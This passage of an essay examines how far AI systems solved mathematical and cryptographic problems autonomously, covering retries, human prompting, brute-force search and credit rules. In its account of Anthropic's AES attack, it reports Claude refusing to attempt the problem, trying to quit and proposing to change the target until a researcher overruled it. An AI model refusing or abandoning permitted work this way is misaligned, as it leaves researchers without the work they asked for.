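The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award this prize before late November 2028, because a solution must first appear in a suitable publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. In its 4 December statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute acknowledged that Alpöge had announced a formally verified proof but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It announced no decision on the prize.

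The emphasis on understanding suggests that the people who eventually explain those 17 million lines may also be contributors. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong here, since mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. But whoever turns the code into an argument that people can follow will also have done something valuable, and the prize rules don't explicitly provide for them.

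The institute has faced a dispute over credit before, with no AI involved. In 2010 it awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture to Grigori Perelman. He turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose work his proof built on, had contributed no less than he had.

### Authors and inventors

Scientific journals also have to name people, and they require authors to be able to answer for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to have made a substantial contribution, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accepted accountability for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position that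 year. Researchers must disclose how they used AI.

These rules don't cover how much an AI contributed. A model could supply every idea in a paper and still not be an author, so a paper with only human authors is no evidence that humans had the ideas. Many journals also publish what each author did, using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT, which includes conceiving the project, writing software and checking results. The list describes people's roles, but adding a column for AI systems would make it similar to the Chowla-set table.

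Acuaviva and Acuaviva hold that authors should not only be accountable for a result but also understand it well enough to explain, defend and correct it. Some recent work would not meet this standard. Tian and Narayanan describe a paper by Papailiopoulos on how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered the agents, which developed the arguments and drafted the paper. He said afterwards that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan tentatively graded its reasoning A-0. A person can accept responsibility for such a proof, but it is unclear what that achieves if they could not find an error in it.

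Under patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance treats an AI system as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database, so an AI cannot be an inventor or joint inventor. Under the traditional test, a human inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

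The previous guidance, from February 2024, applied a test meant for joint inventors, which was whether each person's contribution was significant compared with the whole invention. Under the 2025 guidance, that test applies only when there are several human inventors. If one person works with an AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

This works well when a chemist has an idea for a molecule and uses an agent to calculate its properties. It works less well when the chemist asks for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and the agent proposes one. The agent cannot be the inventor, and the chemist may not have conceived the molecule, in which case nobody may be entitled to a patent. An applicant who credits the decisive idea to AI therefore puts the patent at risk. This is a stronger reason not to disclose the AI's contribution than any the Acuavivas describe.

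All three institutions can decide whom to credit without determining what the AI did, so the name on a prize, paper or patent doesn't show that the AI contributed little.

### Contributions and abilities

Even with a complete list of contributors, we may not know what an AI system can do alone, because the list records the help the system received but not whether it needed that help.

In their table, Aliabadi and colleagues attribute the order-distribution reduction to a focused run, which came after an expert had broken the problem into smaller questions. However, their log excerpts show that Co-Scientist stated the rule in answer to the first broad prompt, which gave the definition, an example and a suggestion to begin with clock-like groups. The expert's later work was evidently unnecessary for this step. For the results about ever larger clocks, people supplied or repaired the arguments,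 and we cannot tell whether the system would have produced them on another attempt.

To find out whether the help was necessary, someone has to remove it and run the system again. In the lemma example, the mathematicians could give a new agent only the statement of the theorem and let it try ten times. If it proved the theorem in seven runs, their plan was helpful but not necessary. If it failed every time, the plan was probably essential, though an eleventh run might still succeed. The original proof would have the same list of contributors in both cases.

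Such an experiment tests autonomy in operation, so people who prefer lists still need the operational reading to know what an agent can do. The exception is a list whose human entries are almost empty. Liam Price's single prompt for Erdős problem 1196, for example, shows that the model could solve the problem without an expert's guidance. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's entry is long, and it remains unknown whether Claude could have found the proof with someone else asking the questions.

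## How much human help sits before and after the run

A count of interventions would include Alpöge's steering of Claude during its work on the Riemann hypothesis, but it leaves out whatever people do before the first instruction and after the final answer. Before the run, people choose the problem, word it and build the scaffold. Afterward, they may run the agent again, choose among its answers, and check and rewrite the one they publish.

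Only some of this help contributes part of the solution. A simple test is whether the help supplied anything about the answer that the agent would otherwise have had to work out.

| Human help | Can it carry part of the solution? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tractable problem | No, but it makes success more likely |
| Repairing the statement | Yes, if the new wording reveals the answer or removes the hard cases |
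| Writing the prompt | Yes, if it contains a hint |
| Building the scaffold | Yes, if someone tailors it to the problem; a general scaffold supplies only a way of working |
| Encouraging the model | No, unless the person also says which approach to pursue |
| Rerunning | No, unless a person changes something after seeing why a run failed |
| Picking the best output | Yes, if picking takes judgement that the agent lacks |
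| Checking and rewriting | Yes, if a person repairs a gap; checking alone carries nothing |

### Choosing and wording the problem

Suppose a mathematician reads a new theorem, sees that it would probably settle an open question, and gives an agent that question without comment. The agent still has to find the theorem and apply it, so the mathematician has supplied none of the solution. But the agent would probably do worse on the next open question. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have posed.

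The wording of a problem can reveal much more of the solution than the choice of problem does. In the second round of First Proof, one problem asked whether a certain kind of symmetry exists. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed it, told the organisers beforehand that a solution needed three steps, and that the first was to realise the answer should be yes. If they had written "prove that it exists", they would have done that step for the AI systems. Problem 2 gave away its answer by asking for a proof that a certain limit equals √3.

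Knowing the answer in advance can prevent a lot of wasted work. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one system failed Problem 1 because it tried to prove that no structure of the required kind exists, when one does. Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors, whose research produced Problem 7, made the same mistake when they spent two or three hours trying to prove something false. They then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

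### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 involved several kinds of help. Erdős asked how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Without further conditions the question is trivial, because we can set a equal to n. Both products are then n! × b!, and the gap is b, which can be as large as we like. A sensible version has to exclude such cases, for instance by keeping a and b below some fixed fraction of n.

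The statement on Bloom's website was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had meant. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes what happened in January 2026:

1. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean.
2. Contributors to the website discussed what Erdős must have intended. They agreed that Barreto had a partial result, because the proof dealt with a different version.
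3. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version they had settled on. It answered that it could.
4. On 6 January, Aristotle produced a formal proof based on that answer.
5. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a readable paper, much of which he rewrote himself.

The contributors repaired the statement, and Barreto gave the new version to GPT-5.2 Pro. He chose to have it extend the first argument instead of asking for a fresh one. That was a mild hint that the argument was worth extending, but these steps included no guidance on how to extend it.

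For a while, people thought that the second proof used a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant that the AI systems had not worked autonomously. Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Terence Tao vouched that the result was autonomous. Everyone accepted the follow-up prompt as compatible with autonomy.

Tao said that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously". The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that this was after some initial feedback, which fits the exchange on 4 and 5 January. On a strict reading, the second attempt was unaided only if it counts as a new run with a better question. "More or less" is a fair way to avoid that argument. The Decoder dropped the qualification in a subheading, writing that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem "on its own".

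The formalisation was also the work of an AI system, so it does not make the two systems together less autonomous, but it does matter to a claim about GPT-5.2 Pro alone. In the online discussion under cod1r's *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee explained that Aristotle can take an English proof as a guide and, if the proof is correct, has a good chance of translating it into Lean. On that account, Aristotle translates and checks an argument that another system has found.

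Aristotle, an AI system that formalises proofs in Lean, sometimes repairs a proof as well as translating it. For one Erdős problem, about matching whole numbers to their multiples, ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on a rule for pairing items in two collections. The rule was supposed to give different items different partners, but it didn't. The mathematicians noticed this only after Aristotle had finished the Lean version, as they recount in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. If a person had formalised the proof, they would have had to repair it themselves, and part of the solution would have been human.

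### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. According to the summary of Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model achieved these results "mostly autonomously and mostly without human intervention". The detailed account of each discovery uses weaker wording than the summary.

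| | HAWK | Weakened AES |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the summary | A researcher "worked together with Claude" over a week | A researcher's scaffold let Claude discover the attack "fully autonomously" |
| Wording in the detailed account | "Semi-autonomously" | "Almost entirely autonomously" |
| Help before the run | A scaffold for several cooperating agents, with mathematical software and published papers | A scaffold for proposing hypotheses and testing them |
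| Help during the run | Occasional guidance on managing the project | Decisions about the target, and encouragement |
| Help after the run | Checking, which was fairly easy because the attack can be run | Several hundred hours of study, checking and writing |
| Cost of using the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |

The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and contributed no cryptography. Anthropic describes the researcher's advice as mostly project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The researcher also provided a scaffold that let agents send each other messages, which turned out to be important. Two agents looked into the key idea, and one rejected it too early. The other found a way to make it work, and after more messages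 they agreed that they had an attack.

The AES run needed more human prompting. At first, Claude would not work on the problem because it considered any improvement impossible, and it ended its early runs with messages to that effect. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold with instructions to look for genuinely new ideas and made some progress on a six-round version of AES.

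Next, the researcher asked "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning the seven-round version. Over the next day or so, the researcher sent three more messages, telling Claude to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, refusing its proposal to switch to a different cipher, and repeating that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Three days later, Claude found the main idea. A few days after that, it had refined the attack and produced about a billion tokens in total.

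Anthropic counts these last three messages as the only "substantive prompts" of the final stage. But the two earlier messages were at least as important, because one led Claude to rebuild the scaffold and the other set the target.

*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026) points out that the researcher said nothing particularly helpful, "just 'keep trying.'" This is right about the cryptography, since no message contained a technique and the researcher could not have known that a better attack existed. Still, Claude tried to give up and later to change the subject, and the researcher overruled it both times. Without those messages, there would probably have been no attack on seven-round AES.

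"Fully autonomously" is therefore wrong on the operational reading. "Almost entirely autonomously" is reasonable, particularly because Anthropic printed the messages, typing errors included, so readers can judge them. Anthropic did not print the HAWK researcher's messages, so readers have to take its word that they were nontechnical, and "worked together with Claude" sounds like a larger role than project management.

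Other descriptions of the HAWK result vary just as much. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, credits AI with helping in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), has two human authors, Straznickas and Weis, both from Anthropic. Weis also wrote the article that inspired the bounty on the NIST seeds.

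The two results needed very different amounts of human work after the runs. The HAWK attack recovers a secret key for a small version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES attack would take far too many operations to run, so people had to study the argument. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a method that Claude had found in a week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) concludes that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. By Anthropic's account, its researchers validated Claude's claim and prepared the paper, which would mean that they made the result credible but did not supply any of it.

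### The two rounds of First Proof

The First Proof project handled human help in two ways. In February 2026, it published ten problems and gave anyone about a week to work on them before it released the answers. The organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, enforced no rules on human input and asked only that participants ideally share a complete transcript. In their own tests, they gave each system one attempt with no follow-up, although they expected they could "coax" better answers from the systems by interacting with them.

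OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training and, according to Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026), claimed correct answers to six of the ten problems. OpenAI described its supervision as limited and disclosed four kinds of help:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- For some attempts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented.
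- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

The suggestions to retry a strategy could have supplied part of a solution. The strategies were the model's own, but knowing which approach deserves more effort is often a large part of solving a problem. Expert comments could also have helped if they showed the model where a proof was weak. Without the transcripts, a reader can't tell how much either mattered.

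This prompting broke no enforced rules, though The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called it "rule-breaking". OpenAI itself said the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

*A First Proof Sprint* (2026), from a smaller entrant, discloses more. It records about 48 hours of work by a person called Joe, two instances of Claude that wrote proofs, and OpenAI's Codex, which checked them. It quotes Joe's prompts and marks where the strategy changed. Some of the prompts read like small talk, such as a remark that the last problem "wasn't so hard apparently", but they also determined what the agents did next. Readers can use the quoted prompts to judge for themselves what counts as help.

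When the answers came out, Scientific American reported that it was too soon to say how many problems AI had solved without human help. The second round avoided this uncertainty because the organisers ran every system themselves, so any human help had to come before the run, as a prompt or a scaffold.

OpenAI used a single prompt for all ten problems, which told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". The AES researcher gave Claude much the same encouragement, but OpenAI wrote its version in advance, so the run had no interventions. OpenAI's encouragement was also easier to justify, because each problem was known to have a proof of at most eight pages, while nobody knew whether a better attack on AES existed.

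The other three entrants were academic teams that used their own scaffolds. Two of these scaffolds relied mainly on the model that OpenAI entered without a scaffold, so comparing the results gives some idea of what a scaffold adds.

| System | Main model | Cost | Verdict on Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a prompt only | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | Rejected |
| ProofCouncil, from the IMProofBench team | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186, without Problem 6 | Minor revisions |
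| Moonshot Harness, from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | Rejected |

On Problem 3, about probabilities, ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that the referees considered new. Its attempt cost $712, compared with $16 for ChatGPT's. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic scaffolds can improve on the underlying model, at substantial cost. But the evidence is thin because each system had only one run, and UCLA's scaffold failed on Problem 3 after spending $637. If the teams wrote their scaffolds before seeing the problems, the scaffolds did not contain hints about particular problems.

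The organisers reported a few remaining human actions. They fixed minor formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling, and ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. Neither looks like mathematical help, but a retry can raise a system's chances of success even without hints.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability p in each run. A run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

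1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each run has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

| Number of runs | 2% chance per run | 0.1% chance per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

A developer who ran the agent 100 times and published the one success could truthfully say that nobody intervened in that run. A customer who tried a similar problem once would most likely get a wrong answer.

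Low success rates are realistic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports on a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which 1% to 2% of attempts had succeeded. How much repeated runs would help depends on how the successes are spread across problems. If the model had a 2% chance on every problem, 100 runs on each would solve about 87% of them. If it always solved 2% of the problems and never solved the rest, 100 runs on each would still solve only 2%. Adamczewski and Bloom's reruns of FrontierMath Erdős look closer to the second case, since GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 every time and never solved most of the others.

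Developers can choose which problems to report, just as they can with runs. When OpenAI released ten new proofs in the summer of 2026 and said each cost less than $2,000, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If there were none, the ten solutions cost less than $20,000 in total. If OpenAI tried 500 problems at $2,000 each, the total would have been $1 million, or $100,000 per solution, the same amount Anthropic reported for each of its two attacks.

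### When a rerun belongs to the agent

Whether reruns are human help depends on who decides which run counts. If the delivery agent plans its route 100 times and a short program keeps the shortest valid one, no person has judged the routes, so we can treat the 100 attempts as a single run that used more compute.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria. One agent writes a proof and submits it to Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. If Coq rejects the proof, another agent receives the error message and tries to fix it, and this repeats until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts run out. Aria proved 4,257 lemmas in about 16 days, and the only human action was starting it. It must have failed many times along the way, but those failures are part of how the system works.

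However, a person who has to find the correct proof among incorrect ones contributes expert judgement when the errors are hard to spot. Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced two proofs for Problem 7 of the first round of First Proof, one valid and one invalid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error in the invalid proof as highly concealed, and GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong. With a 2% success rate and 100 runs, a person would typically have to find two correct proofs among 98 incorrect ones, and the agent would not have identified which to submit.

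Many automatic checkers fall between these extremes. If a checker passes every correct proof and 5% of the incorrect ones, about seven of the 100 get through, and five of those are wrong. People then sort the remaining proofs, as they did in the Gemini study of Erdős problems, where most of the answers that passed Aletheia's own checker were flawed. The developer should count that sorting as human help.

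Cheap runs make it less practical for people to sort the results. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Claude Mythos Preview found in a set of about 1,000 runs costing under $20,000 in total. At $20 a run, an expert who read every report carefully would soon cost more than the model.

A person who restarts a failed agent without reading its output contributes almost nothing, because a timer could do the same. If the person reads the output and then changes the prompt or tells the agent to return to a promising strategy, they give the agent information, as OpenAI did with its suggestions in the first round of First Proof.

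Even in a fully automatic loop, someone must first tell the checker what to check. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that turns research papers into Lean, receives a separate file with the exact statements it has to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that formal proofs are very sensitive to how people word the theorem, and that getting the wording right often takes an expert. If the first version of problem 728 had been the only one, Aristotle's proof would have passed every check but left open the question that the website's contributors settled on.

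## Whether code and brute-force search count as the agent's own work

The Aria system works partly by trial and error, resubmitting proofs until a checker accepts one. Claude used a program to trace the curve seeds. In cases like these, a computer carries out most of the steps, and people disagree about whether those steps count as the agent's own work.

One side argues that a program the agent wrote is part of its own reasoning. A model can multiply two ten-digit numbers digit by digit in its own text, or it can write one line of code to multiply them. On this view, it would be odd to credit the model only when it uses the slower method.

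The other side objects that much of this code does not resemble reasoning at all. Brute-force search means testing candidates one after another until one passes a check. A successful search shows that somebody had a fast computer, and it may show very little understanding of the problem. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved a conjecture of Euler's in a paper two sentences long. Euler had believed that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power, but a search on a CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, found that

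27<sup>5</sup> + 84<sup>5</sup> + 110<sup>5</sup> + 133<sup>5</sup> = 144<sup>5</sup>.

Anyone can check the sum, but the paper gives no hint of why these numbers work.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, with help from the programmer John Koch. The proof works roughly as follows:

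1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them.
3. A computer showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it can't be the smallest one that needs five colours.
4. This contradicts the first step, so no map needs five colours.

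The third step took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could check it by hand.

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had read the whole proof of the four-color theorem, and none ever could. He thought a traditional proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it from beginning to end. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon and start accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof when his later results become too hard for anyone to follow. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better reasons to trust computers. He claimed that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof, not that the theorem was false or even doubtful.

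Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how we check it, not what makes it a proof. On his account, a computer extends our ability to check.

Most mathematicians came to accept something like Teller's position, partly because the proof was checked more thoroughly. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier verified the theorem in Coq, including the part that depends on computation. Mathematicians now cite the theorem like any other, though many still regret that the proof does not explain why four colours are enough.

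They also credited Appel and Haken, not the computer or the university that owned it. This supports crediting an agent for a search it chose and programmed, but it doesn't settle the matter. Tymoczko asked whether we know the theorem, not who deserves the credit. Nobody doubted that Appel and Haken understood why their search would answer the question, but people do doubt this about agents.

### Four contributions to a search

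"The agent found it by search" combines four contributions, which may come from different people or systems.

- Choosing what to search means deciding which candidates are worth testing. This usually takes the most understanding.
- Writing the search means turning that choice into a program that works and finishes in time.
- Supplying the check means providing a way to recognise the answer. The problem itself often does this, as when a number has to match a published one.
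- Paying for the compute shows only that someone had the money.

The size of the search affects how much the idea and the computing power each matter. If a laptop can finish the job in an afternoon, the interesting question is why nobody had tried it. Few others could have done a job that needs a data centre for a month, however good their ideas were.

### The curve seeds in numbers

The seeds of the NIST curves show how much time a well-chosen search can save. There are 2<sup>160</sup> possible seeds, and generating that many random 160-bit numbers at a billion per second would take more than 10<sup>31</sup> years.

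Now suppose the searcher guesses that the seeds came from a standard random number generator, started from the clock in 1997 or 1998. Two years contain 63,072,000 seconds, or about 2<sup>26</sup>. The deepest of the five bounty seeds, for P-224, was the 7,026th candidate after its starting time, as Valsorda found. Trying that many candidates for every second means testing

63,072,000 × 7,026 ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 2<sup>39</sup> cases.

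Each candidate takes 20 steps of the generator. At a billion steps per second, one processor core would finish in about two and a half hours.

The hypothesis therefore removed about 160 − 39 = 121 bits, making the search smaller by a factor of roughly 3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. This is an illustrative calculation from Valsorda's figures, and neither he nor Anthropic published it. Claude recovered the generator's states algebraically instead of searching this way. Valsorda's 30 bits measure how much choice the NSA had among usable seeds. The figure of 2<sup>39</sup> is larger because a searcher also has to test the unusable ones.

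The result does not depend much on the details. P-192 was the 139th candidate, so a search for that seed alone would take about three minutes. A searcher with no idea of the date could try every value of a 32-bit clock in about a week. Testing 100 plausible ways the program might have cut the generator's output into bytes would take ten days for 1997 and 1998.

Computing power was never the obstacle, since anyone with a laptop could have found the seeds in 2023, when Valsorda announced the bounty. More computers would not have helped the people who hashed English phrases, because they were testing the wrong candidates.

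The 121 bits do not measure how clever the hypothesis was, because a simple idea like "a programmer used the standard generator and the clock" can rule out a huge number of possibilities. An agent can also search through hypotheses, which is why Cook calls the work a higher-level form of brute force. If Claude had tested 1,000 hypotheses that each took as much computation as this one, that would have added about 10 bits of searching, and the hypothesis that worked would still have reduced the search by about 111 bits.

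### "Claude's Cycles"

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth gives an unusually detailed account of the search an agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used to solve a problem he had been working on for several weeks.

The problem uses a cube of m × m × m points, each with coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each adds 1 to a different coordinate, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had done this for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but they wanted a general rule.

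Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording. In about an hour, Claude went through 31 numbered "explorations", most of which involved writing and running a program. The main steps were these:

1. Claude tried simple formulas, none of which worked.
2. It started a brute-force search for m = 3. There are six ways to assign the three arrows at each of the 27 points, so there were 6<sup>27</sup> possibilities, about 10<sup>21</sup>. The search was too slow.
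3. In exploration 15, it sorted the points into layers by the remainder of i + j + k when divided by m. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next.
4. With the layers built in, another exhaustive search solved m = 3 in a tenth of a second.
5. It ran many randomised searches, then noted after exploration 25 that they could find solutions but no general rule. Its conclusion was "Need pure math."
6. In exploration 30, it returned to an earlier solution from a randomised search and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Exploration 31 turned this into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

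Part of the rule fits in three lines. Let s be the layer. On the first of the three round trips:

- if s = 0, increase i when j = m − 1, and otherwise increase k
- if s = m − 1, increase k when i = 0, and otherwise increase j
- in any other layer, increase k when i = m − 1, and otherwise increase j

For m = 3, this takes the point 022 to 002, then to 000, 001 and 011, and so on through all 27 points.

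Stappers told Claude to record its progress after every program, had to remind it repeatedly, and restarted it when it stopped on errors. He then tested the final program for every odd m from 3 to 101. None of this gave Claude any mathematical ideas, but because of the reminders and restarts, Claude was not "unaided" in the strict sense of running without human intervention.

Claude found the construction, but the tests did not prove that the rule works for every odd m. Knuth wrote that proof himself, and Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, soon formalised it.

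A brute-force program could find such a construction by listing the solutions for m = 3 and trying to extend each one. Knuth later studied all the rules of the same general type, in which the choice depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something in between. Of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3, 760 extend in this way to every odd m, so the program would find a general rule after about six attempts.

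Knuth described this type of rule only after he had seen Claude's example, so the ease of the search doesn't make Claude's achievement trivial. As with the curve seeds, the search is easy for someone who already knows where to look. Knuth writes that Claude found its solution "by deducing where to look".

For even values of m, Claude got stuck, and by the end it could no longer write and run its programs correctly. In a second attempt of about four hours, it spent the last part mostly on making its search faster "instead of looking for an actual construction", as Stappers put it. It made better progress when he suggested a solver from OR-Tools, Google's free toolkit. Claude mostly just searched in the even case, whereas in the odd case it had used searches to produce examples and then looked for a pattern in them. A rule about whether code counts as reasoning would have to treat the two cases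 differently, even though the model and the problem were the same.

Other AI systems then solved the even case. Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a program for even m ≥ 8. He tested it on every even value up to 200 and on some much larger ones. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that the program always works, and Ho did not have to edit the proof.

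### Separating the choice from the code

In Knuth's story, Claude both chose the experiments and programmed them, so it is hard to say which mattered more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two in a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. The model being tested only describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is being tested.

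Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the expert's result in 20 hours, when the expert needed 40, gets a score of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's much older o1 scored 0.07, which means the experts needed only about 7% of its computing to match its result. Older models such as o1 often did little more than try different settings for their first working solution, which is close to brute force. All the models had the same chip, Coder and computing budget, so the roughly thirtyfold difference in efficiency comes from how well each one chose experiments and learned from them.

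Writing the code contributed much less. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the programming. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The Coder was the same model at a slightly lower setting, so the comparison shows only that it makes little difference who writes the code when both are equally competent. It doesn't show that programming skill is unimportant.

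Having a program to check the work seems to matter more. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the program that scores each attempt, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's score fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had access to the scoring program. Still, a system that does well when someone else supplies a fast, reliable check may do considerably worse without one.

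Choosing good experiments did not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted as their best, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The human experts' solutions didn't contain one either. Of those, 72% combined known components and 20% only adjusted a known recipe. Neither the models nor the human experts would therefore meet a standard that requires a new method.

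TasteVal also gives every participant the research problem, which is the largest choice. Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at making that choice. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. An agent may therefore deserve credit for choosing what to search within a problem, but the person who set the problem deserves the credit for choosing it.

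### How many AI results are counterexamples?

People who suspect that AI succeeds in mathematics by brute force often point to counterexamples. A single number for which a statement fails is enough to disprove it for all whole numbers, and a program can search for that number without any theory. Lander and Parkin found a counterexample this way. Testing cases can't usually prove that a statement always holds, because there are infinitely many of them.

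If brute force explained most of AI's recent success, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of the results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted solutions to the 300 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of those people had produced over the previous decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's large release of October 2026, where 78 of the results on 372 problems (21%) were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The two counts probably overlap, so neither independently confirms the other.

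The share of results that are counterexamples is only a rough guide to how an AI system worked. Finding a counterexample can take deep theory, as in the unit distance problem, where OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory. The proof of a general theorem can depend on a huge search, as it does for the four-colour theorem. So these counts do not show that AI systems rarely use brute force, though they do undermine the claim that AI is good only at the kind of result that brute force suits best.

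Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is too little for thousands of agents working in parallel, though it is still a lot of computing by the standards of 1976. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result including failures was about eleven times higher.

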